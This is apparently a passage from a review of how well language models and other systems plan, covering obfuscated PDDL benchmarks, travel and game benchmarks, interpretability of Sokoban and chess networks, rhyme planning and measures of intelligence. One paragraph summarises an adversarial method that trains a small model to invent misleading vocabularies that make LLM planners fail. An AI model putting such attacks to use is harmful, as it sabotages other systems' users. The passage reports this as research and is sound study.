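Every model that solved any tasks did worse with random names, but the newest models' scores fell least. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer, Gemini 3 Pro 13% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Some scores in single domains rose. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 39 blocks-world tasks with random names and 35 with ordinary ones. Random names are unlikely to help, so this suggests differences of about four tasks can arise by chance when each model has only one attempt.

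Obfuscation also doesn't always hide the domain from a model. Google's models show their reasoning, which let Corrêa and colleagues see that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the domain. From the rules alone, it could tell that a task about moving things on a grid was Sokoban. It consistently recognised the blocks world, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. A model that recognises a domain may be able to use a method it learned in training, even if the task is new and it can't repeat a memorised plan.

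If the model depended heavily on such memories, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it failed to recognise. It lost seven in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that recognition doesn't explain its score, since the unrecognised group includes Childsnack and Spanner, where a model can find a simple method without having seen the domain before.

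Misleading names can be harder for a model than random strings. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent such names. It proposed several vocabularies for a task, and a target model tried to plan with each. The small model received a reward when the plan failed, and a further reward for names far in meaning from the originals. The names it learned to produce cut planning success by over 70%, even on fairly easy tasks. The targets were older reasoning models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so the size of the effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro is unknown.

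In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in small blocks-world tasks. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with complete renaming. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible in the current state. Since the states and the shortest plans stayed the same, the names alone must account for the drop. However, the researchers allowed only 2,048 tokens of output, which left little room for the long reasoning that Gemini used on obfuscated tasks.

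Researchers disagree about whether such a drop counts against a model's planning ability. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) keeps action names meaningful, on the grounds that obfuscation tests symbol manipulation rather than the everyday planning that developers make claims about. People would probably also plan worse if a truck were called "hbt". But the formal definition of a plan doesn't depend on names, and a system that needs familiar ones may fail in an unfamiliar factory or computer network. Reporting scores for both meaningful and obfuscated names shows how much a model depends on familiar ones.

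### The two budgets

Each planner ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and 30 minutes per task, and usually needed only seconds for the tasks it solved. The language models ran on large clusters of graphics processors. DeepSeek-R1 takes up more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, over 125 times what each planner had. Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse on the obfuscated tasks, where the names were random, but it used much more computation on them, writing many more reasoning tokens and sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

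Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that the models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. The near tie between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu holds only for these budgets, and a small increase in the planners' resources would have put them ahead of Gemini. If LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had run in parallel on three cores, with 8 GiB of memory each, they would together have solved at least 253 tasks. More attempts might have helped Gemini as well.

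The scoring was also more lenient than the competition's rules. Corrêa and colleagues counted an invalid plan as a failure on that task only, while in the learning track the entrant would have forfeited the whole domain. A model could avoid most of this penalty by checking its plans with a validator before submitting them. It would then return only valid plans, but it still would not be guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists.

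The comparison covers only satisficing planning. Corrêa and colleagues point out that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning, because a language model cannot guarantee that no shorter plan exists.

### Models released since spring 2026

There seem to be no published results on PDDL tasks for models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The closest substitute is a test with sliding puzzles, in which the player moves numbered tiles around a 4-by-4 board with one empty cell. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) gave seven models 320 boards whose shortest solutions have 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves. Some boards had one to three blocked cells. The prompt asked for a shortest solution. Each model had three attempts per board and had to write the whole solution at once, without tools.

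| Model | Plans that reached the goal | Shortest plans | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 0.83 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 0.81 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 0.34 |

The score works like the competition's satisficing score, with the number of moves as the cost.

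OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every board on every attempt, including 80 further boards that needed 50 or 60 moves, so success rates alone can't distinguish them. Yet even Astra missed the shortest solution in nearly three quarters of its attempts, and on the 80 longer boards its solutions had about 71 unnecessary moves on average, which more than doubled their length. On these boards, the three models reliably find a solution (satisficing planning) but are still far from reliably finding the shortest one (optimal planning).

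The choice of boards limits the comparison with classical planners. Cheng and Ling needed to be certain of the shortest solutions, so they kept only boards that can be solved with every move bringing a tile closer to its place. On these boards, A* never has to follow a move that takes a tile further away if it uses the tiles' total distance from their places as its estimate. Most sliding puzzles require some moves like that, and these puzzles may also be harder for the models.

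Other puzzles are still difficult for the newest models, so perfect success on sliding puzzles evidently doesn't carry over to every task that requires a sequence of moves. *MindTopo* (2026) is a set of puzzles about topology, the study of properties, such as connectedness, that stretching doesn't change. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average on its planning tasks, 49.8%. On the easy level it scored 81.9%, while people scored 99.9%.

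### Travel plans and game worlds

Because few people describe their problems in PDDL, several benchmarks present planning tasks in everyday language, most often planning a trip, and use a program to check the plans. Models score much lower on these than on competition tasks. In *DeepPlanning* (2026), the best model produced fully correct travel plans in 35.0% of cases. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 533 solvable travel tasks. The best, GPT-5.6, got 46.2% entirely right, while the median model got 6.6%.

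One reason is that a travel plan can fail in many ways. *DeepPlanning* reports that models meet most of the individual requirements, but a single scheduling conflict or budget overrun makes the whole plan fail. In *WorldTravel* (2026), the average share of feasible plans fell from 36.3% with six or seven constraints to 3.4% with ten or eleven. If the models met each constraint independently with the same probability, the first figure would imply about 86% per constraint, and the second would be close to 20% rather than 3.4%. Constraints probably interfere with one another, as when a later flight makes a timed museum ticket useless, or the tasks with more constraints also contain harder constraints.

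These tests also require the model to do things that PDDL tasks leave out, which are working out what the request means, looking up flights and hotels, and keeping track of prices and opening hours. The score combines all of these with planning, so it can be a misleading measure of planning alone, as in *TREK*. Its tasks describe travellers, such as a family with children, without saying which facilities they need, and a program compares the bookings with a fixed list. GPT-5.6 failed this check on 53.7% of the tasks where it applied. Its next most common failure, leaving too little time to get from one place to another, affected 13.3%. Most of its lost points therefore reflect wrong guesses about what travellers want, which better planning would not correct.

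*TREK* also has 267 impossible tasks, and GPT-5.6 gave the correct reason for refusing 97.0% of them. This is far above o1-preview's 27% on impossible blocks-world tasks, but the two results measure different things. A *TREK* trip is impossible because a particular hotel or flight doesn't exist or the budget is too small. A model can discover this by looking things up and adding prices, without ruling out every possible sequence of actions.

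Valmeekam and colleagues object more broadly that most travel benchmarks test scheduling rather than planning. Scheduling mainly means assigning times and resources to things that have to be done anyway. It is NP-hard, whereas classical planning is PSPACE-complete and so probably harder in the worst case. The objection is sound by definition, but not every planning task is harder than a travel plan, as GPT-5's perfect score in Spanner shows.

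Game worlds are closer to classical planning because actions change what the player can do next. *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks from a role-playing game in which a character has to gather materials, make equipment and defeat a monster. The model sees all the rules at the start and writes the whole plan as Python code, which a simulator runs. The easiest tasks take about 40 actions on average and the hardest more than 900. Of the 25 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, Grok-4 solved the most standard tasks, 91.7%, followed by GPT-5 with 83.9%. On the hardest level, where the character must also improve its skills and some of the available equipment is impossible to make, Grok-4 solved 65% and GPT-5 20%.

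*HeroBench* adds long chains of dependent steps, exact quantities and distracting information, and its simulator makes the results as easy to check as those of a PDDL test. The benchmark also records why plans fail. GPT-5 failed 16.1% of the standard tasks, and in about half of those failures its only mistake was choosing the wrong equipment. That choice depends on formulas for attack and resistance, so it tests arithmetic as well as planning. GPT-oss-120b, a smaller open model, failed 40.6% of all tasks because it wrote invalid code. Readers who saw only its 8.9% success rate could easily mistake this coding problem for an inability to plan.

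## Does a high score show that a system looks ahead?

A high score shows that a system produces valid plans for the tasks in the test, but not how it finds them. It may look ahead, working out where each action would lead before choosing one, or it may follow a policy that maps each situation directly to an action. Both methods can produce the same plans. To tell them apart, researchers either change the task and see how the system responds, or examine the system's internal activity. They have had most success with a small neural network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They can predict from its activity where it will push boxes 50 steps later, and they can make it follow a different plan by altering that activity.

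### Two kinds of definition

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, judge planning by behaviour. They ask whether a definition should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly, just because it works differently inside. They look instead for three properties: the system handles new situations, learns from fairly little data and performs better with more computation time.

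A process definition of planning specifies how the system must reach its decision. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning as "mentally simulating the future consequences associated with potential courses of action" and selecting the best one.

The two definitions classify a lookup table differently. Suppose someone takes the delivery task with twelve cities and ten packages, fixes the destinations, works out the best next action for each of the roughly 1.65 trillion states, and stores each answer in one byte. The table takes up 1.65 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, and always gives a shortest plan. Judged by its behaviour on these tasks, it plans perfectly, but under the process definition it doesn't plan at all, because it never predicts what an action will do and only returns answers that someone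 worked out beforehand.

Trained networks are harder to classify, because they may predict consequences in a form that nobody designed. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore say that a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by these plans when it acts, even if it has no explicit world model.

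Researchers on AI risk have debated a looser and a stricter sense of planning. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects other people's assessments of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, compared two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program: one that plays out many possible continuations before each move (tree search), and one that takes the move its network outputs. Garfinkel thought that only the version with tree search plans in the strict sense, because a planner can keep thinking about a position and reach better decisions without learning anything new. He conceded that a network might plan in a looser sense if a single pass through it did something equivalent to a search, but he doubted that eight layers would be nearly enough.

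Carlsmith's own view was close to the looser sense. He thought a system plans if something like a simulation takes place and the output depends on it in the right way. He took Garfinkel to require more: that thinking leaves the system with a better policy. Carlsmith's test for this would be to give the system the same input twice and see whether its earlier thinking helps it do better the second time. But Garfinkel's example doesn't require a lasting change. A planner that finds better and better plans for half an hour and then forgets them would fit Garfinkel's description but fail Carlsmith's test.

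### Changing the goal or the rules

If the delivery company's customers move to other cities, the lookup table becomes useless. There are 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, ways to assign destinations to ten packages, and a table that covered them all would need about 10²³ entries. A system that looks ahead needs only the new goal, because its world model is still accurate. Researchers can therefore change the goal and see whether the system adapts at once or only after more training.

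In PDDL benchmarks, the goal changes with every task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 new tasks, which practically rules out a memorised table. It could still have used a recipe for a whole domain, such as the one for Spanner, which works for any number of nuts without look-ahead.

Psychologists use a small version of this test called the two-step task. A participant chooses between two symbols, A and B. Each symbol usually leads to its own second choice but occasionally leads to the other symbol's, and the second choice can win money. Suppose the participant picks A, gets the second choice that usually follows B, and wins. A participant who repeats whatever was rewarded will pick A again, while one who uses a world model will switch to B, because B is more likely to lead back to that second choice. People behave as if they mix the two methods, according to Kuperwajs and colleagues.

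Researchers also warn that such results can mislead. Some have argued that a learner without a world model can produce the pattern expected of a planner if its learning method is sophisticated enough. Others have argued that a person who plans with mistaken beliefs about the task can look like someone who doesn't plan.

One shortcut, the successor representation, stores how often each later state tends to follow a choice. A driver using it might remember only that the northern road leads to three stops in Lille and one in Nantes on an average trip, and the western road to one in Lille and three in Nantes. If a stop in Lille pays one euro and a stop in Nantes pays nothing, the northern road is worth three euros and the western road one. When the payment moves to Nantes, the two values swap, and the driver changes roads at once without imagining any journeys. But if the western road then stops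 reaching Nantes, the stored numbers are out of date, and the driver will keep choosing it until new trips correct them. A test can therefore detect this shortcut by changing the rules, but not by changing only the goal.

### Giving the system more time to think

Garfinkel's criterion suggests another test, which is whether a system's decisions improve when it gets extra computation on the same task without retraining. Guez and colleagues ran this test on DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network that plays Sokoban on a 10-by-10 board with four boxes. The network learned by trial and error from rewards, with no built-in rules of the game or search procedure. Before each move, the version that later researchers studied most runs its three layers three times and carries the results over to the next move.

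It did well on the other behavioural criteria. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, against 84% for a network that explicitly simulates future moves. With seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

To test whether extra computation time helps, Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, but the network could keep computing. On medium-difficulty levels, performance improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network didn't benefit.

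In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network and studied this effect more closely. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16. The network solved some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early in those levels, which could block the rest of the solution.

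Early in a level, the network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses points with every step. It seems to use most of these cycles for extra computation, though some may be accidental. The researchers recorded 13,702 cycles. The plan they could read from the network's activity was worse than usual when a cycle began, and it improved about 60% faster during cycles than at other times. Six forced steps at the start of a level eliminated about three quarters of the early cycles. In versions trained with a smaller penalty for standing still, standing still replaced much of the walking.

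Extra time helps many procedures that don't involve planning. A program that removes noise from a photograph may do better with more rounds, though it doesn't predict the consequences of any action. Testing whether extra time improves performance can also miss planning, because a network that looks ahead in a single fixed pass can't use more time. More time doesn't remove every limit either. On boards with one long zigzag path, DRC solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however much extra time it had.

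Guez and colleagues also compared a larger DRC with a conventional tree search guided by a small network. The DRC solved 80% of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes, while the tree search solved 94% in ten hours. Both results depend on the time allowed, even though only the tree search has a search procedure that people wrote.

### Inferring how far people look ahead

Researchers who study people also have to infer planning from behaviour. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) did so with a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many for anyone to go through.

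The model behind this work, which Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, scores a position by adding up patterns on the board, such as nearly complete lines, and then builds a tree of possible moves. At each step it extends the line of play that looks best for both sides. If a move scores 8 at first but a reply by the opponent could lower it to 3, the model replaces the 8 with the 3 and may switch to another move. It drops moves with low scores, and it makes humanlike mistakes because it includes random noise and sometimes leaves a pattern out of its calculation. The researchers adjust its settings to predict an individual's moves as well as possible, then use the fitted model to estimate that person's planning depth.

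By this measure, experts look further ahead than novices, and they also overlook fewer patterns. However, the researchers inferred the depth from a fitted model and did not observe it directly. If a player found good moves by judging positions in a way that the model can't represent, the fitted depth might be greater than the depth the player actually searched.

Chess researchers have argued about the same problem for decades. When Adriaan de Groot asked players in the 1940s to think aloud, he found no difference in how stronger and weaker players searched. But stronger players were better at rebuilding positions from memory, which suggested that they recognise more patterns. In later experiments, time pressure and counting backwards hurt experts more than novices. This suggests that expert skill depends on search, since these disturbances should leave pattern recognition intact.

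A larger study used about 12.5 million online chess games. For each position, the researchers used a chess program to estimate how much a deep search would improve on the move that looks best without one. Players spent longer on positions where that benefit was larger, and the effect was greater in stronger players. Similarly, DRC walks in a circle to take extra time when its plan is still poor. In both cases the timing is evidence that the computation matters for the decision, but it doesn't show what the computation is.

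### Reading a plan inside a Sokoban network

With an artificial network, researchers can examine the computation itself, often using a probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict something from the network's activity. Bush and colleagues used two kinds of probe for each square of the Sokoban board. One predicted whether the player would step onto the square again and from which direction, and the other predicted whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. The smallest probes had only 160 parameters each and took only the activity for a single square as input, so they could hardly have computed the solution themselves. Similar probes trained on the board instead of the network's activity did far worse.

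On difficult levels, a box probe by Taufeeque and colleagues predicted at least 90% of moves 50 steps before they happened. The network therefore contains this information, but a probe can also detect information that the network doesn't use.

To test whether the network uses the information the probes detect, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. Without intervention, the network took the short one. They then added to its activity the patterns that the probes associated with "never go here" on the short route and with the first step of the long one. If the patterns were part of a plan, the network should now take the long route. As a control, they added patterns from untrained probes.

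| Layer altered | Player takes the long route | Control | Box takes the long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network's plan influences its actions, although the levels were specially made. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise intervention on standard hard levels and redirected boxes as intended 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted success in at least one of the three alternative directions. Many of the failures were pushes that would have left a box stuck, and the network tended to avoid these even after the intervention.

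It is less clear whether the network evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues show levels in which it first plans a direct route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one that works. When they held the player still for five steps, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the benefit from extra thinking time. These results fit a network that checks and improves its plans, but the researchers interpreted the examples of revised routes by eye.

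Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define search as producing several complete or partial plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network stores a value for each plan, and the levels that needed more thinking time weren't those where A* examined more states. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

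A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025), explains much of how the network forms its plan. It examined all 96 of the network's channels, each of which is a map of the board, and identified 59 that hold paths. One of them, for instance, is active on the squares from which a box will later move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the gap, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

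The connections between the channels extend each path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They encode how a push changes a box's position, so they form part of a learned world model. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route form. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers tested their account by multiplying the strength of the path-extending connections by 1.4. The network then solved a 40-by-40 board, although it had been trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

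This is good evidence of planning as Bush and colleagues define it, because the network forms paths, rejects those that can't work and acts on what remains. It is weaker evidence of search in the stricter sense, since suppressing the weaker of two path segments differs from comparing the predicted outcomes of whole plans. The mechanism also depends on a game in which the network can represent its plan on a map. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment.

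### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose network can propose a move in a single pass, without a separate search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network considers later moves. They chose tactical puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without thinking ahead. They replaced parts of the network's activity and measured how its choice of move changed. Replacing activity at the squares where later moves in the best line would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. Disabling a single connection that carried information between such squares made the correct move much less likely.

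In these positions, the network's choice depends on something like a simulation of future moves, so it meets Carlsmith's looser criterion. It fails Garfinkel's stricter one because a single pass can't be extended. Jenner and colleagues caution that they followed only one line of play, so they can't tell whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. The amount of look-ahead varied greatly between positions, so a result from selected puzzles may not hold for an ordinary game.

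Look-ahead doesn't guarantee a good move either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, for which the network seems to find the right move partway through its computation but then choose a wrong one. It argues that preferences learned in training can override the look-ahead. If so, a wrong answer, like a right one, doesn't prove whether a system looked ahead.

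### Rhymes in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could in principle produce a line of verse without representing how the line will end. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's model Haiku selects possible rhyme words in advance. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides this behaviour into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents the coming rhyme by the end of the first line. In backward planning, that representation influences the words in the middle of the second line so that they lead up to the rhyme. The same can happen in an answer about an elephant, where the model has to write "an" before "elephant".

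The paper tests 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Its main method is steering, which adds to a model's activity the average difference between two kinds of activity, such as those for two rhyme families. Steering changed both forward and backward planning across the models.

Other studies from 2026 are more cautious. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested the Qwen-3 family and found that steering reliably changed the rhyme only in the larger models (8 to 14 billion parameters), where it altered the middle of the line as well as the last word. To test for backward planning, the study kept the altered middle of the line and had the model finish the line without steering. If those words had been preparing the new rhyme, the model should have tended to end on it. Instead, it returned to the original rhyme almost 60% of the time. That figure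 is somewhat too high, because the test used only couplets that the model had originally rhymed correctly. Even so, the words in the middle of the line seem to have done little to prepare for the rhyme.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses probes instead of steering to look for the coming rhyme at the line break. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, it finds a clear effect only in the largest model, and no effect distinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The studies' results therefore differ on how large a model must be to prepare a rhyme in advance. Their methods probably explain part of the difference, since steering can push a model towards a rhyme it would not have prepared by itself, while a simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

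Rhyme may also be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looks for planning in small models with a tool that splits their activity into separate features. Some of these features correspond to rhyme families, probably because the training text contains so many poems and nursery rhymes. The paper found no comparable features for computer code or cooking, so its method could not locate planning there, though the paper notes that the models may still plan in some other way.

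A rhyme is also a much smaller problem than a PDDL task. The model has to end a line with a suitable word, and a poor word choice earlier in the line seldom makes that impossible, whereas one wrong push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable. A model that prepares a rhyme shows that look-ahead can arise in a network trained to predict text, but it doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro used the same ability to produce its valid plans. Gemini could have looked ahead inside the network or in its reasoning tokens, or it could have solved some tasks with a recipe and no look-ahead. Google doesn't publish the model's parameters, so outside researchers can't repeat the Sokoban experiments on it and have to rely on its behaviour and the reasoning it displays.

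## Does exhaustive search count as planning ability?

A program that uses exhaustive search looks ahead by applying the world model to one state after another, in a fixed order, until it reaches the goal. But it has no way to judge which states to try first, so its work grows with the number of states. Some researchers think this has no bearing on a system's ability, while others think ability mostly means finding a solution quickly. They often disagree only about what the word "ability" means, but the choice between their views can reverse a ranking when a test has a generous time limit or none.

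### From 5 blocks to 15

Suppose a program solves blocks-world tasks by going through all the arrangements of the blocks. With one block there is one arrangement, and with two there are three: both on the table, A on B, or B on A. If we leave out states in which a robot arm is holding a block, the number of arrangements a(n) for n blocks follows the rule

a(n) = (2n − 1) a(n − 1) − (n − 1)(n − 2) a(n − 2).

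For three blocks this gives 5 × 3 − 2 × 1 × 1 = 13. The times below assume that the program examines a million arrangements per second and has enough memory to keep track of them. The program may find the goal early, but in the worst case it needs the full time.

| Blocks | Arrangements | Time to examine them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 501 | half a millisecond |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 59 seconds |
| 11 | 824,073,141 | 14 minutes |
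| 12 | 12,470,162,233 | 3.5 hours |
| 15 | about 6.6 × 10¹³ | 2 years |
| 20 | about 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 10 million years |

Whether the program passes a test depends on the time limit. It is certain to solve a ten-block task if given five minutes, but may not if given only thirty seconds. In the competition's usual 30 minutes, it can solve any task with up to 11 blocks, or up to 13 on a computer a thousand times faster. It would solve each of PlanBench's blocks-world tasks, which have at most five blocks, in about a millisecond or less.

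The simple method of putting every block on the table and then rebuilding the stacks needs at most 30 moves for 15 blocks and almost no search. But its plans are often longer than necessary, and it works only in the blocks world. Exhaustive search works in any domain with finitely many states, and it finds a shortest plan if it examines states in order of their distance from the start.

### The case for giving it full credit

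Exhaustive search has several properties that a test of planning is supposed to detect. It works out the consequences of actions from a world model, and it can pursue a new goal without any training. It is also complete, meaning it finds a plan whenever one exists, and it can prove that a task is impossible. Random names do not affect its performance. It even passes Garfinkel's test of planning in the strict sense, since it can solve more tasks with more computation time.

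The best-known theoretical support for ignoring efficiency comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments therefore count for more. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits long has a weight of 1/1024, and each further bit halves the weight.

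One of their examples shows how planning affects the score. An agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there earns a small reward, while climbing earns nothing at first and then a larger reward for sliding down. Although all rewards halve with every step, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much over two steps as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs and earns a higher score in this environment.

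AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. Before each action, it considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, giving simpler ones more weight. It then works through all possible future interactions and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This is exhaustive search over possible worlds as well as possible actions. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter add that even if one could, calculating the expected rewards would be infeasible.

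They accept that nobody can build the agent at the top of their scale, because they distinguish a definition from a practical test. They compare intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. They argue that it is better to define the concept as cleanly as possible and accept that tests only approximate it. The same reasoning applies to planning. If planning ability meant a high score within 30 minutes, a portfolio with a schedule tailored to that limit would by definition have more planning ability.

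Legg and Hutter also considered adding limited resources to their definition of intelligence, and called the idea "either superfluous, or wrong". It would be superfluous if limits are unavoidable, because every real agent's performance already reflects them. It would be wrong if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, since it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also pointed out that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller. They would even count an impossibly large lookup table as intelligent if it succeeded in a wide range of environments.

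The first half of this argument has a gap. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits however long the agent takes. A program that needs two years to choose its first move receives the same reward as one that needs one second. The formula therefore doesn't reflect the limits of real agents unless someone builds a clock into the environments. The rat example is about brain size and is less convincing for time, since many people would hesitate to call two chess players equally good if one needed a year for every move.

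The formula also gives exhaustive planners less support than it seems to. An exhaustive planner must be given the transition function, while Legg and Hutter's agents must learn from experience how each environment works. A program that could only search a given PDDL task would score low however efficiently it searched, because it is too narrow. Legg and Hutter expect IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to score low for the same reason, since it can only play chess.

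### Putting a clock into the test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence into a test that people could run on any kind of agent at any speed. They object that ignoring time makes intelligent systems look easier to build than they are, because an inefficient exhaustive search might then qualify as intelligent. They also estimate that Legg and Hutter's formula would put about 95% of the weight on the 16 or so trivial environments with a complexity of at most four bits. The score would therefore depend little on the larger tasks where exhaustive search becomes impractical.

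Psychologists have long distinguished speed tests from power tests. A speed test measures how quickly people solve items that most of them could solve eventually. A power test, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call a "potential" test, measures how difficult an item a person can solve, so time matters less. Psychologists usually class intelligence tests as power tests, reasoning that less able people wouldn't solve the hardest items even with unlimited time. That is plausible for people, who get stuck or give up, but exhaustive search is a counterexample among machines. With unlimited time, it would solve every item without any insight into the blocks world. A power test for machines therefore needs some limit on computation.

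A fair rule for such a limit is hard to write. Suppose the tester gives each agent a minute in an environment and adds up its rewards. An agent whose choices are barely better than chance might earn 0.01 per action, but if it acts a thousand times per second, it collects 600 points. A careful agent that earns 0.9 per action and acts once per second collects only 54.

The tester could instead use the average reward per action in balanced environments, where random actions earn nothing on average. An agent with no ability could still score well by stopping while it is ahead. Suppose each random action earns either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent acts at random until its average is positive, then does nothing for the rest of the test. Half the time, it stops after one action with a perfect average of 1. If it is fast enough to take as many actions as it needs, its expected score is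 π/2 − 1, or about 0.57.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's remedy is to ignore some of the agent's final actions if it stops early. If the agent completes n actions and the last one comes at time t in a test of length τ, only the first n × t/τ actions (rounded down) count. An agent that makes 100 actions in the first six seconds of a minute and then stops is judged on its first ten. One that stops after a single lucky action scores zero because none of its actions count.

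They also designed a test that adapts to the agent's speed. The first environment is as simple as possible and lasts a microsecond. Each new environment lasts 50% longer than the one before. Its complexity rises after a positive reward and falls after a negative one, by up to half. The score is the average reward so far, so the tester can stop at any moment and still have an estimate. After 35 environments, each lasts about a second. A slow agent scores nothing in the early rounds, but these matter less as the test continues. The importance of speed therefore depends on how long the test runs.

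Exhaustive search would probably do badly in this test. If its work doubles with every additional bit of complexity, 50% more time lets it handle only about 0.6 more bits in each round. After a series of successes, the complexity would rise much faster than that. This prediction is rough because, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out, an environment with a long description can still be easy.

### Dividing the result by its cost

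Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wanted to include efficiency in the measure itself. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he proposed measuring how small a target an agent hits. One counts the possible outcomes that the agent would consider at least as good as the one it achieved, then divides by the total number of possible outcomes. The result is usually given in bits, where each additional bit means that the target is half as large. Reaching one particular arrangement of ten blocks, out of 58,941,091 possible arrangements, scores 25.8 bits. An exhaustive search that reaches it scores the same as any other method, so Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence as the optimisation achieved divided by the resources used.

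In the table below, the resource is the number of arrangements the exhaustive search examines in the worst case, or the largest number of moves the simple method makes.

| Blocks | Optimisation achieved | Exhaustive search: bits per arrangement | Simple method: bits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.0 bits | 0.018 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 25.8 bits | 0.0000004 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 45.9 bits | 0.0000000000007 | 1.5 |

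The simple method is about 50 times as efficient as exhaustive search with five blocks and about two trillion times as efficient with 15, although both methods produce valid plans. The ratio therefore reflects what many people find unsatisfactory about exhaustive search.

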